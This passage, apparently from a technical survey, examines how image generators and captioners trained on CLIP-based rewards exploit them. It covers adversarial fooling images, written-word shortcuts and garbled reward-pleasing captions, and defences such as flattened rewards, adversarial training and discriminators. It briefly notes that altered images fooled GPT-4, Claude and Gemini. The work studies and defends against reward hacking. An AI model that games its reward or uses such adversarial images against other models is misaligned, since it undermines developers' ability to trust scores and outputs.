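In the first test, the prompts were the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The researchers made one image by gradient ascent from random noise. They made another by altering an existing picture, changing each colour value by at most 15 of its 255 steps. They made a third without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that ran for 18,000 rounds. In each round, the algorithm generated about 31 latent codes, Stable Diffusion's decoder turned them into pictures, and CLIP scored them.

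| Image | Cosine similarity to the ten titles |
|---|---|
| The artwork that matches the title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent from noise | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Altered picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Search without gradients | 0.32 to 0.38 |

For the title "Mona Lisa", the image made from noise scored 0.55 and the painting scored 0.32. On CLIP's classification scale, that gap gives odds of about ten billion to one in favour of the image made from noise. The third image shows that an optimizer can find such an image without the scorer's weights, though the search took much longer and the scores were only slightly higher than those of the real artworks.

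Freiberger and colleagues then repeated the test with 25 ImageNet classes. The image made from noise outscored 99.92% of the validation photos of those classes when both were scored against the photo's class name. The altered picture outscored 99.76%, and the image made without gradients outscored 97.92%. On the other 975 classes, which the optimizer had never used, the images outscored between 74% and 89% of the photos.

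The researchers attribute this to the modality gap, in which CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions. Even a well-matched image and caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which leaves room for much higher scores. An image unlike any photograph can have a vector outside the usual image region and nearer the text region, which brings it closer to many captions at once.

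Geometry allows this. If n text vectors all have a cosine of c with one another, a vector in the middle of them has a cosine with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

For ten texts with c = 0.5, this is 0.74, so one image could in principle score well above 0.55 for all of them.

One measurement supports the explanation. The altered picture still looks much like the original, but the cosine similarity between their CLIP image vectors is only 0.29, so the alteration moved the vector far from the original's.

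Freiberger and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP by moving its image vectors and text vectors towards each other. They shifted each set by a quarter of the difference between the two averages, which closed half the gap. The existing fooling images then beat only 1% to 3% of the photos, but new ones made for the shifted model beat 39% to 63%. The second result matters more when CLIP is used as a reward, because a generator in training would keep optimizing against the shifted model. Because half the gap remained, the experiment doesn't show whether closing it completely would remove the weakness.

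The problem also affects models other than OpenAI's CLIP. Fooling images made for SigLIP and for BLIP, another image-text model, scored clearly higher than real photos. Those made for a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder scored about as high as the photos. Each image was made for a specific model, so the results show that the models share a type of weakness, but not that one image would fool them all.

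A detector is another possible defence. The researchers trained a network to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, and it was right 99.01% of the time, but they hadn't made the altered pictures to evade it. If the detector were part of the reward, a generator could learn to evade it while still raising the CLIP score.

### Gradients that draw recognizable pictures

CLIP's gradients also contain a lot of information about what things look like. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and changed the pixels themselves over 3,400 steps, without any generator. They maximized

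$$\cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\lVert x\rVert_1$$

V and T are CLIP's image and text encoders, p is the prompt, and A randomly rotates, shifts, rescales or recolours the image and sometimes adds noise. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes fine speckle. The image began at 64 by 64 pixels and grew to 128 and then 224.

The results are recognizable. The image for "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" shows what the prompt describes, and pictures of famous actors look like the actors. CLIP models trained on only 12 or 15 million image-text pairs produced much worse images than OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million.

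Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognizable pictures in only 100 steps. They built each image from layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimized all the layers together:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

P<sub>r</sub> is the layer with r by r pixels, and the tanh function keeps the brightness values in range. A number in a coarse layer controls a whole block of the final image, so its slope is roughly the sum of the slopes in that block. This sum is large when the slopes have the same sign, but it nearly cancels when neighbouring pixels have slopes of opposite sign, as they do for a noise-like pattern. Broad shapes therefore develop faster than fine patterns. This is probably only part of the explanation, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method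 works so well.

Three images illustrate the effect. Optimizing the pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern. Averaging over altered copies of the image and three CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. The evidence is visual, with no human ratings or count of failures. The finest layer can still hold any pattern, so the method makes adversarial patterns less likely but doesn't rule them out.

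An image without noise-like patterns can still exploit the CLIP score by spelling out the prompt. Suppressing noise did not stop the optimizer from writing words in the image, so Fort and Whitaker added a penalty for similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition."

An image can also raise its CLIP score while showing something the prompt doesn't describe. Kazemi and colleagues tried the prompt "A beautiful landscape" three times and got explicit imagery, which Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged each time. That checker also relies on CLIP vectors, so its flags are not fully independent evidence.

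### Checking with a second scorer

A pattern that exploits details of one network may not affect a different one. Researchers often test this with R-precision, the share of generated images for which a scoring model picks the right caption from a list.

Liu and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photos, with 100 candidate captions for each image. They compared their method with BigSleep, an earlier program that also optimizes BigGAN's latent codes with CLIP. CLIP was one judge, and the other was an older retrieval model that neither program had optimized:

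| Images | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

CLIP matched BigSleep's images to their captions more reliably than it matched real photos, but the older model failed on most of BigSleep's images. BigSleep's unphotographic style may explain some of that drop. FuseDream did far better with the older model, but we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from AugCLIP, which averages the score over altered copies of an image. FuseDream also started with 10,000 random latent codes and optimized a combination of the best ones.

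Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) ran a more systematic test in 3D graphics. In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, they optimized a neural radiance field, a small network that stores the colour and density at every point in a scene. A program rendered the scene from random camera angles, and CLIP scored the views. The researchers made two objects for each of 153 captions and judged them from a camera height they had not used in training.

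They used three scorers for both optimization and evaluation. Two were CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, trained on the same data. The third was LiT, which Google trained in the same way on 3.6 billion different image-text pairs.

| Scorer used to optimize | Judged by CLIP B/32 | Judged by CLIP B/16 | Judged by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photos) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
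| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Each scorer recognized the objects optimized for it more often than it recognized real photos, while every other scorer recognized those objects less often than photos. Jain and colleagues describe this as overfitting. The advantage remained at a new camera height, so it didn't depend on one exact view.

The apparent size of the problem depends on which model is used to evaluate the images. Objects optimized for CLIP B/32 did almost as well as photos when evaluated with CLIP B/16, but LiT recognized fewer than half of them. Checking only with a closely related CLIP model would have hidden most of the gap between these objects and photos. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) uses this kind of check, optimizing objects with a ViT-B/16 model and evaluating them with CLIP ViT-B/32.

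A high score from a second model doesn't prove that the image fits the prompt, because both models may, for example, respond to written words. Noise-like patterns can also carry over from one model to another. Fort and Whitaker cite earlier work in which altered images fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, although the attackers had no access to those models' weights.

A low score from the second model shows that the gain was partly specific to the first scorer, but the second model may simply be worse at scoring that style of image. Jain and colleagues thought that optimizing for LiT produced the most detailed objects, yet these scored no better under CLIP B/32 than objects optimized for CLIP B/16.

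The difficulty of the test also matters. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of ten prompts about a person's status or profession, specifying a man or a woman, and had another CLIP model choose between "man" and "woman". It chose the gender given in the prompt at least 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the images contained something both models recognized, but choosing between two labels tests little of the rest of the picture.

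### What the generator allows

A generator with fixed weights limits the search, because the optimizer can only choose among pictures the generator is able to draw. If G turns a latent code z into an image, the slope of the score with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z\,s=J_G(z)^{T}\,\nabla_x\,s$$

J<sub>G</sub> describes how each pixel changes with each entry of the code. If no change in the code can produce a pattern, that pattern doesn't affect the search, however much it would raise the CLIP score.

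The dog that scored as a cat shows that this protection is incomplete, even with a generator trained on photos. The fooling image that Freiberger and colleagues found without gradients also shows this. They searched a latent code of 7,056 numbers instead of the finished image's 338,688 colour values. Their image scored much lower than the ones made with gradients, which could be because of either the smaller search space or the lack of gradients.

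In Dream Fields, Jain and colleagues added restrictions one at a time, which gives a clearer comparison. A radiance field can put material anywhere, and with only the CLIP score to guide it, the program filled the view with semi-transparent clumps that raised the score but looked wrong to people. Every version was optimized with CLIP B/16 and tested with two other models. CLIP B/32 recognized 31% of the first version's objects, and LiT recognized 11%. Cropping the views at random made almost no difference. A rule that most light must pass through the scene didn't help alone, but adding random backgrounds behind the object raised the two figures from 24% and 8% to 44% and 26%. A better network and a box around the scene raised them to 65% and 39%.

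Fine-tuning removes part of this protection because changing the generator's weights also changes which pictures it can draw. Each update combines gradients from many prompts, so it consistently reinforces any pattern that raises the score for all of them. CLIPMasterPrints shows that such patterns exist for CLIP. A generator could learn one and add it to every picture, whereas an optimizer working on a single image has to find its pattern again each time. The garish, oversaturated look that Hong and colleagues saw after training on HPS might be an example, although they didn't test for this.

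### Rewards with steep slopes

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking during fine-tuning as an adversarial attack in which the generator is the attacker. They suspect that the reward is least reliable where it is steep, because a tiny change to the image can then raise it a lot. Their method replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of the image:

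$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert$$

The approximation on the right follows from the same reasoning as the gain from many small pixel changes. In it, the new reward subtracts a penalty for how steeply the score changes as the image changes. This removes much of the advantage of an image that scores well only because of a precisely tuned pattern, but little of the advantage of one that still scores well after a small change.

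The method computes the small change to the generated image that would lower the reward most, applies it, and uses the gradient at the changed image. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update. The method doesn't require retraining the scorer.

To test their suspicion, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured the reward's steepness during training. As the reward became steeper, the images scored lower on two preference scorers that weren't used for training. The correlation was −0.80 for PickScore, which like HPSv2 is built on CLIP, and −0.67 for ImageReward, which is built on BLIP. These measurements come from successive points in training, so anything else that changed steadily could produce a similar correlation.

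They then added the method to several ways of backpropagating a reward into the generator. AlignProp and ReFL are two of them:

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

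Ordinary AlignProp raised the trained reward, HPS, but lowered PickScore, which is a mild sign of reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores rose. HPS rose seven points more than it had with ordinary AlignProp, so flattening seems to have improved the optimization generally as well as discouraging exploits. The training method made a larger difference than flattening did, since ordinary ReFL beat AlignProp with the flattened reward on every measure.

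The gains were smaller on newer generators. Training Stable Diffusion 3 with ReFL changed its PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 with the ordinary reward and to 22.41 with the flattened one. In a study covering SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, 17 people preferred the flattened version's images in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance and 57% to 68% for fit to the prompt. Kim and Sim say their study is too small for firm conclusions.

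All these experiments used a preference scorer as the reward. Plain CLIP similarity may also have steep regions, as FuseDream's attack suggests, but any benefit could differ in size.

### Making the scorer harder to exploit

Flattening changes how the generator uses the scorer. Adversarial training changes the scorer itself, by training it on the worst small change to each image:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell(\phi;\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

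φ stands for the scorer's weights and ℓ for its training loss. Each round of training finds the change δ that raises ℓ most, then adjusts φ to lower it. The score from a CLIP encoder trained this way should change more gradually as the image changes, so an optimizer would gain less from many tiny changes. Kim and Sim cite earlier work in which guiding a diffusion model with adversarially trained classifiers improved its images. But they consider adversarial training impractical for preference scorers because it needs a larger model and more human labels. Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that it had worked on small datasets but that no solution had emerged for large models.

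A scorer could also keep learning while the generator trains. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs the generator FLUX.1-dev with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from 13,000 examples made by a stronger model. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as examples. If the generator produces a pattern that causes the discriminator to misclassify its images, the discriminator can learn to recognize that pattern in its next update, which a frozen reward can't do.

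For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model with the same architecture on the same examples and then froze it. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on UniGen-Bench, a test of how well images follow prompts, fell from 59.8 after 50 steps to 58.0 after 400. With a discriminator updated during training, the score was 62.2 after 400 steps and 63.4 after 800. FAIL also uses the example images directly when it updates the generator, so the discriminator updates may not explain the whole difference.

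Ma and colleagues list CLIP as a possible basis for the discriminator, but their experiments instead use the vision model DINOv3, FLUX.1-dev itself and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The experiments offer some evidence on whether access to gradients makes exploitation more likely, because the researchers trained with each discriminator twice, once by backpropagating its gradient and once using only its score. On HPSv3, a preference scorer not used in this training, the results ranged from 10.3 to 12.4 with gradients and from 11.3 to 11.4 without. Training with DINOv3 gave the lowest score with gradients. The researchers think its gradients may be easier to exploit, but they also point out that it doesn't receive the prompt.

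With longer training, the version that used only scores collapsed after about 450 steps, while the one that used gradients was still improving after 2,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it is safer to train with gradients or with scores alone. Its discriminators also kept changing, unlike a fixed CLIP reward.

The discriminator can also be used alongside a fixed reward. When Ma and colleagues backpropagated HPSv3 alone, the model scored 12.2 on HPSv3 and 58.5 on UniGen-Bench. Adding the discriminator raised the scores to 12.9 and 60.9. Even without the discriminator, the UniGen-Bench score was well above the original FLUX.1-dev's 51.8 and about the same as the 58.2 it reached after ordinary fine-tuning on the examples. Ma and colleagues describe the HPSv3-only result as reward hacking, but that training seems to have missed a possible improvement in following prompts rather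 than made the model worse at it.

Flattening and adversarial training protect only against changes within the radius ρ. A generator doesn't have to stay within ρ of any real picture, and the strongest fooling images in CLIPMasterPrints began as noise. Adding a written word is also a much larger change than these methods usually allow for, so a scorer with gentle slopes could still reward it.

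## Does CLIP's weak grasp of word relations make the exploits worse?

CLIP's weak grasp of word relations probably makes the exploits somewhat worse, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. CLIP is good at detecting whether the things named in a prompt appear in a picture, but poor at judging how they are arranged. A generator trained on its score therefore gains little from getting the arrangement right, which makes shortcuts such as written words relatively more rewarding. The weakness has limits, though, since colours and shapes matched the prompt more often when researchers optimized images for CLIP similarity.

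Compositional understanding means knowing which attribute belongs to which object, how many objects there are, and who does what to whom. A model without it treats a caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order.

### A caption as a sum of its words

Suppose a caption's vector t is simply the sum of its word vectors w<sub>k</sub>. Its cosine similarity with an image vector v is then

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{\sum_k v\cdot w_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

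"A red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" contain the same seven words, so they have the same vector, and any given image gets the same score for both. If a picture of one scene scores higher than a picture of the other, perhaps because its shapes are clearer, it will score higher for both prompts, even though it is wrong for one of them.

In this formula, each word adds its own term to the score. A picture can score higher by matching "cube" more strongly, regardless of what the cube is standing on. Writing "cube" in a corner of the picture could also raise the score.

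CLIP's text encoder processes the words in order and can give the two captions different vectors. Benchmarks measure how much that difference affects the score.

### What the benchmarks found

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, with a matching image for each caption. In one pair, the captions describe three people and two windows, and two people and three windows. The benchmark has three scores:

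| Score | What the model must get right | Chance | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The caption for each of the two images | 25% | 30.8% | 89.5% |
| Image | The image for each of the two captions | 25% | 10.5% | 88.5% |
| Group | All of these | 16.7% | 8.0% | 85.5% |

The image score is the most relevant to rewards because it holds the prompt fixed and compares images. CLIP did worse than random guessing on it. Random guessing sometimes picks the right image for each caption, but a bag-of-words model always gives the higher score to the same image for both captions, so its image score is zero. CLIP's image score was also zero when both images came from the same photo series.

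Winoground also tests other abilities. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). It has 28,748 tests of attributes and 23,937 of relations. Each test pairs an image with two captions, one correct and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so random guessing would score 50%. CLIP chose the correct caption in 62% of the attribute tests, and averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

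In the same study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hypothesis, consistent with their results, for why CLIP's training allows this. When they shuffled the words in every caption, most models could still match captions to images nearly as well as before. CLIP is trained to do this matching, and a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can do well without learning much about word order.

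ARO is flawed because a reader can reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that judges plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar benchmarks, at least one of them beat all 17 CLIP models tested. A high score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of compositional understanding. CLIP's low scores still count against it, because it failed even though the text alone was often enough to find the answer.

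For their replacement benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible wrong captions, checked them by hand, and balanced the set so that neither text-only model could beat chance. Chance is again 50%:

| Change that makes the caption wrong | CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | CLIP ViT-H/14 (LAION) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 90.9% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Replace an attribute | 80.1% | 84.8% | 99% |
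| Replace a relation | 69.2% | 71.8% | 97% |
| Add an object | 77.2% | 92.1% | 99% |
| Add an attribute | 68.8% | 85.8% | 99% |
| Swap two objects | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Swap two attributes | 64.0% | 73.1% | 100% |

Both models do best when the wrong caption names an object that isn't in the picture, and worst or nearly worst when it rearranges the words of the correct caption. The larger model improves most on wrong captions that add an object or attribute. PickScore and HPSv2 are ViT-H/14 models with further training on human preferences.

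SugarCrepe also found that a popular repair, fine-tuning CLIP on captions with swapped or replaced words, helps less than older tests suggested. The repair raised accuracy from 72% to 94% on swaps made in the older style, but only from 63% to 76% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs reached 71% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

### Where the arrangement gets lost

CLIP's encoders may each record the arrangement even though the score hardly reflects it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this on computer-generated scenes with two objects. For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour from CLIP's vector. With eight colours to choose from, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. But when CLIP had to choose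 between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time, and 50% on a second set of scenes with animals.

A classifier can do fairly well without this information, so the team also trained encoders to recognise every attribute without linking it to an object. Classifiers still reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors, which are fairer baselines than the 12% expected from guessing. Classifiers reached 96% on CLIP's image vectors, compared with the 66% baseline, which is clear evidence that its image encoder records the arrangement. The evidence is weaker for its text encoder, where they reached 100% compared with 85%.

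Koishigarina and colleagues then left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text vector by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

$$\langle f_{\text{image}},\,A f_{\text{text}}\rangle$$

They trained A on correct captions and versions with the attributes swapped. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the first set of scenes and from 50% to 94% on the second. The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller, from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps and from 63% to 69% on ARO's attributes. Recognition of single objects became slightly worse.

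Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem. According to their proof, a model that compares single vectors by cosine similarity can't represent both basic image content and the pairing of attributes with objects. The argument has two steps. An image of two objects must have a vector halfway between the vectors of the single objects, so that it is close to both. And a red car must have nearly the same vector as any other car, plus a small push towards "red". For objects x and y with attributes a and b, the combined vector then points in the direction of

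$$(1-\delta)\,(i(x)+i(y))+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

Here i(x) and i(y) are the object vectors, t(a) and t(b) are the attribute vectors, and δ, p and q are small constants. Swapping the attributes leaves the sum unchanged.

The proof depends on "red" pushing every object's vector in essentially the same direction. Suppose instead that each combination also adds a component m of its own, so that a red cube is the sum of red, cube and m(red, cube). The vectors of the two arrangements then differ by

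$$m(\text{red, cube})+m(\text{blue, sphere})-m(\text{blue, cube})-m(\text{red, sphere})$$

If the push has a component that depends systematically on the combination, the arrangement can affect the score. This differs from the random variation in the push's direction that Kang and colleagues allow for.

Later work supports the first step of the proof but disputes its conclusion. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (*How can embedding models bind concepts?*, 2026) found that adding up object vectors reproduces about 90% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors for two-object scenes, and 75% to 84% in its image vectors on one set of scenes. But CLIP has no simple rule for building an object's vector from its colour and shape. The researchers conclude that it effectively memorizes combinations, which makes it hard for the two encoders to agree on new ones. They also trained small models from scratch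 on artificial scenes. With enough variety in the training data, these models learned to match new combinations correctly by using interactions between colour and shape.

This could explain how each encoder can represent the arrangement when the score doesn't reflect it. If the combination-specific parts of the image and text vectors point in unrelated directions, they add almost nothing to the cosine. Koishigarina and colleagues measured something close to this when they compared the weights of their image and text classifiers. The cosine similarity was only 0.09 to 0.20, but it rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 after they applied the matrix.

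Kang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the vectors of all image patches and words and train a small network on the table of similarities between them. This raised CLIP's accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 30.5% to 63.7%, where chance is 25%.

The problem persists in newer encoders. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' accuracy when they judge objects and relations together and when they judge them separately. At the third level of complexity, SigLIP 2 was right 18.9% of the time when it judged them together and 33.7% when it judged them separately. At the fifth level, the figures were 9.2% and 24.7%. OpenCLIP showed similar gaps.

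Fine-tuning continues to bring moderate gains. The model in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) averages 57.8% across composition benchmarks, 5.8 points above CLIP. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains of 14.4% on ARO's relations but only 5.8% on its attributes. Some earlier gains came from training on deliberately altered captions, which often makes models worse on natural data, according to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026).

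### From weak composition to written words

The argument that weak composition encourages exploits has four steps, and the evidence for them varies:

1. **CLIP's score barely reflects the arrangement.** The benchmarks support this well, although most of them vary the caption rather than the image.
2. **A CLIP reward therefore gives a generator little reason to arrange things correctly.** This follows from the first step, but the size of the effect depends on the generator and the training method.
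3. **The generator raises its score mainly by making each word's presence stronger.** Experiments that optimize images for CLIP offer partial support.
4. **Writing the words is a cheap way to do that.** Text-erasing experiments and VQGAN+CLIP show that CLIP rewards writing, but they don't show that its weak grasp of composition contributes.

In a 2026 student project at Stanford, students had a language model write six slightly wrong versions of the caption for each of 100 photographs. The correct captions had an average CLIP score of 0.3038, while the highest-scoring wrong caption for each photograph averaged 0.3051. CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 36% of the photographs, but for only 17% of those that tested spatial relations. Random guessing would give 14%.

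By comparison, matching words in web images added about 0.035 to the score in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that the right arrangement adds 0.002 to an image's score and a written word adds 0.035. The 0.002 is only an illustration, since the students compared captions rather than images. In the formula for a fully trained generator, a bonus of Δ multiplies the odds of a feature by e<sup>Δ/β</sup>. With β = 0.01, training would multiply the odds of the right arrangement by 1.2 and the odds of the written word by 33, so even a weak preference for the right arrangement would have some effect.

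However, image generators can write words in their images even when CLIP's weak grasp of word relations plays no part. VQGAN+CLIP drew letters for prompts such as "peas", which contain no word relations to misunderstand. The letters mostly disappeared when Materzyńska and colleagues removed CLIP's ability to read, although their method did nothing specific to improve its grasp of word relations.

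A better grasp of word relations might not discourage generators from writing in their images either. A scorer that accounts for word order and recognizes written text might give a full score to an image of the whole prompt printed as a sentence. It might at least give a lower score to scattered words, like the pieces of "Third Eye" in CLIPDraw's picture.

### What optimizing for CLIP does to composition

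Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, provide the most direct test of the second and third steps. Their method leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it starts, using 50 steps of gradient ascent on a reward. A penalty keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives. They compared four rewards on SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that draws an image in one step. To measure whether objects had the right attributes, they used BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images:

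| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 44.5 | 56.9 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 66.3 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 63.4 | 50.7 | 62.4 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2.1 | 64.4 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 77.2 | 61.0 | 73.3 | 5.61 |
| All four | 78.3 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 5.70 |

Plain CLIP similarity raised all three attribute scores by about ten points, so it gives a generator some useful signal. It also did better than PickScore on all three attributes and better than HPSv2.1 on two. The three scorers use CLIP models of the same size, so training on human preferences doesn't seem to have made PickScore and HPSv2.1 much better at judging attributes.

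ImageReward did best, but the comparison may favour it because both it and the model that measured the attributes are built on BLIP. Some of its lead could come from weaknesses the two share.

In a smaller comparison, with 50 prompts per category, a higher CLIP score didn't always mean better composition. Optimizing CLIP alone raised the score from 0.362 to 0.483 and the colour result from 60.4 to 70.1. Optimizing all four rewards raised the CLIP score less, to 0.437, but the colour result more, to 82.1. Some of the extra CLIP score must have come from something other than better colours. Eyring and colleagues didn't count written words in the images, so writing is only one possible source.

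An older method called DOODL also adjusts the starting noise to raise CLIP similarity, but works with a 50-step generator. It raised the CLIP score from 0.261 to 0.289. The colour result improved by five points and the texture result by one, while the shape result fell slightly.

Higher attribute scores can also come from drawing an object that was missing before. The GenEval benchmark, which uses an object detector, helps separate this from better arrangement. Eyring and colleagues ran it before and after optimizing all four rewards together:

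| Generator | Two objects present | Two objects in the right colours | Two objects in the right positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 38% → 72% | 9% → 27% | 5% → 15% |
| SD-Turbo | 51% → 82% | 14% → 33% | 7% → 12% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 66% → 84% | 20% → 35% | 9% → 13% |
| HyperSDXL | 76% → 90% | 21% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| FLUX-schnell | 80% → 90% | 43% → 56% | 18% → 21% |

An image can't have both objects in the right positions unless both are present. For SD-Turbo, dividing the position score by the two-object score gives 14% before optimization and 15% after, so nearly all of its improvement in position could come from drawing both objects more often. The same calculation for colours gives 27% and 40%, so drawing both objects more often doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement in colours. These estimates are rough because the categories use different prompts. Positions improved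 somewhat more for PixArt-α DMD and HyperSDXL.

This pattern fits a reward that responds strongly to the presence of objects, moderately to their colours and weakly to their positions. But ImageReward contributed to these results too, so they can't be attributed to CLIP. The generators may be partly responsible. Some use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for those generators to draw relations correctly.

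The Stanford students also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CLIPScore, using reinforcement learning and 5,600 prompts. Composition hardly changed, with attribute binding going from 0.387 to 0.389, counting from 0.451 to 0.449 and spatial relations from 0.274 to 0.288. But the reward stayed almost flat during the single pass through the prompts, so the experiment can't show whether a generator that reached a high CLIP score would compose better. It is also weak evidence because it was a short course project.

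The students also tried subtracting the average score of the wrong captions from the score of the correct one. If a wrong caption contains the same words in a different order, a word written in the picture should raise both scores, so the subtraction should largely cancel its effect. They didn't check the pictures for written words, and this reward didn't clearly improve composition either.

### Captions written to please CLIP

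The link between word order and exploitation is easier to see when CLIP rewards a model for writing captions. The image is fixed, and the model can change the text in any way that raises the score. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) compares captions from models trained on CLIPScore with captions from models trained on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions.

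Training a captioning model on CLIPScore raised its score from 0.759 to 0.860. CLIP could then use the model's captions to find the right photo 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for captions written by people. The retrieval test used the same CLIP model as the evaluation score, so it isn't an independent check. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, fell from 124.9 to 11.2. One caption about parked planes ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

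The captions still mentioned more of the details that people had listed for each image than captions produced after training on CIDEr did. For example, they included 20.8% of the words for the background, compared with 13.1%. The model had learned to name relevant things, but the CLIP reward did little to encourage proper sentences.

To fix this, the researchers corrupted human-written captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small network trained to distinguish the corrupted captions from the originals, and added that network's output to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and the repeated words mostly disappeared, while retrieval fell to 35.8%. Penalizing broken word order removed much of the exploit, but the added network scores only the text, so it can't check whether a grammatical caption correctly describes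 the arrangement in the image.

In a comparison on 50 images, people preferred the repaired captions to those from the same model before reward training by 52% to 37% for objects and by 57% to 37% for attributes. They were almost evenly split on relations between objects, at 44.6% to 44.2%.

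## Can the reward be made to ignore written words?

So far, developers can only partly make the reward ignore written words. They can make CLIP less responsive to writing, stop rewarding similarity above a limit, penalize any text in the picture, or replace CLIP with a vision-language judge. Each approach removes some of the incentive to write the prompt into the picture, but few studies have trained a generator against the repaired reward. Most of these repairs also cause problems when a prompt asks for text.

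### Repairs inside CLIP

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, added an artificial word, DP, to the text CLIP receives. They put it directly before the name of the object, as in "a photo of a DP dog". CLIP turns each word into a vector before processing the text, and they trained only the vector for DP, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged.

They used photos from 100 ImageNet classes, and made a copy of each with the name of a wrong class written on it. The training loss is

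$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(w_y,\bar x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(w_j,\bar x)/\tau}}+3\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{DP}})$$

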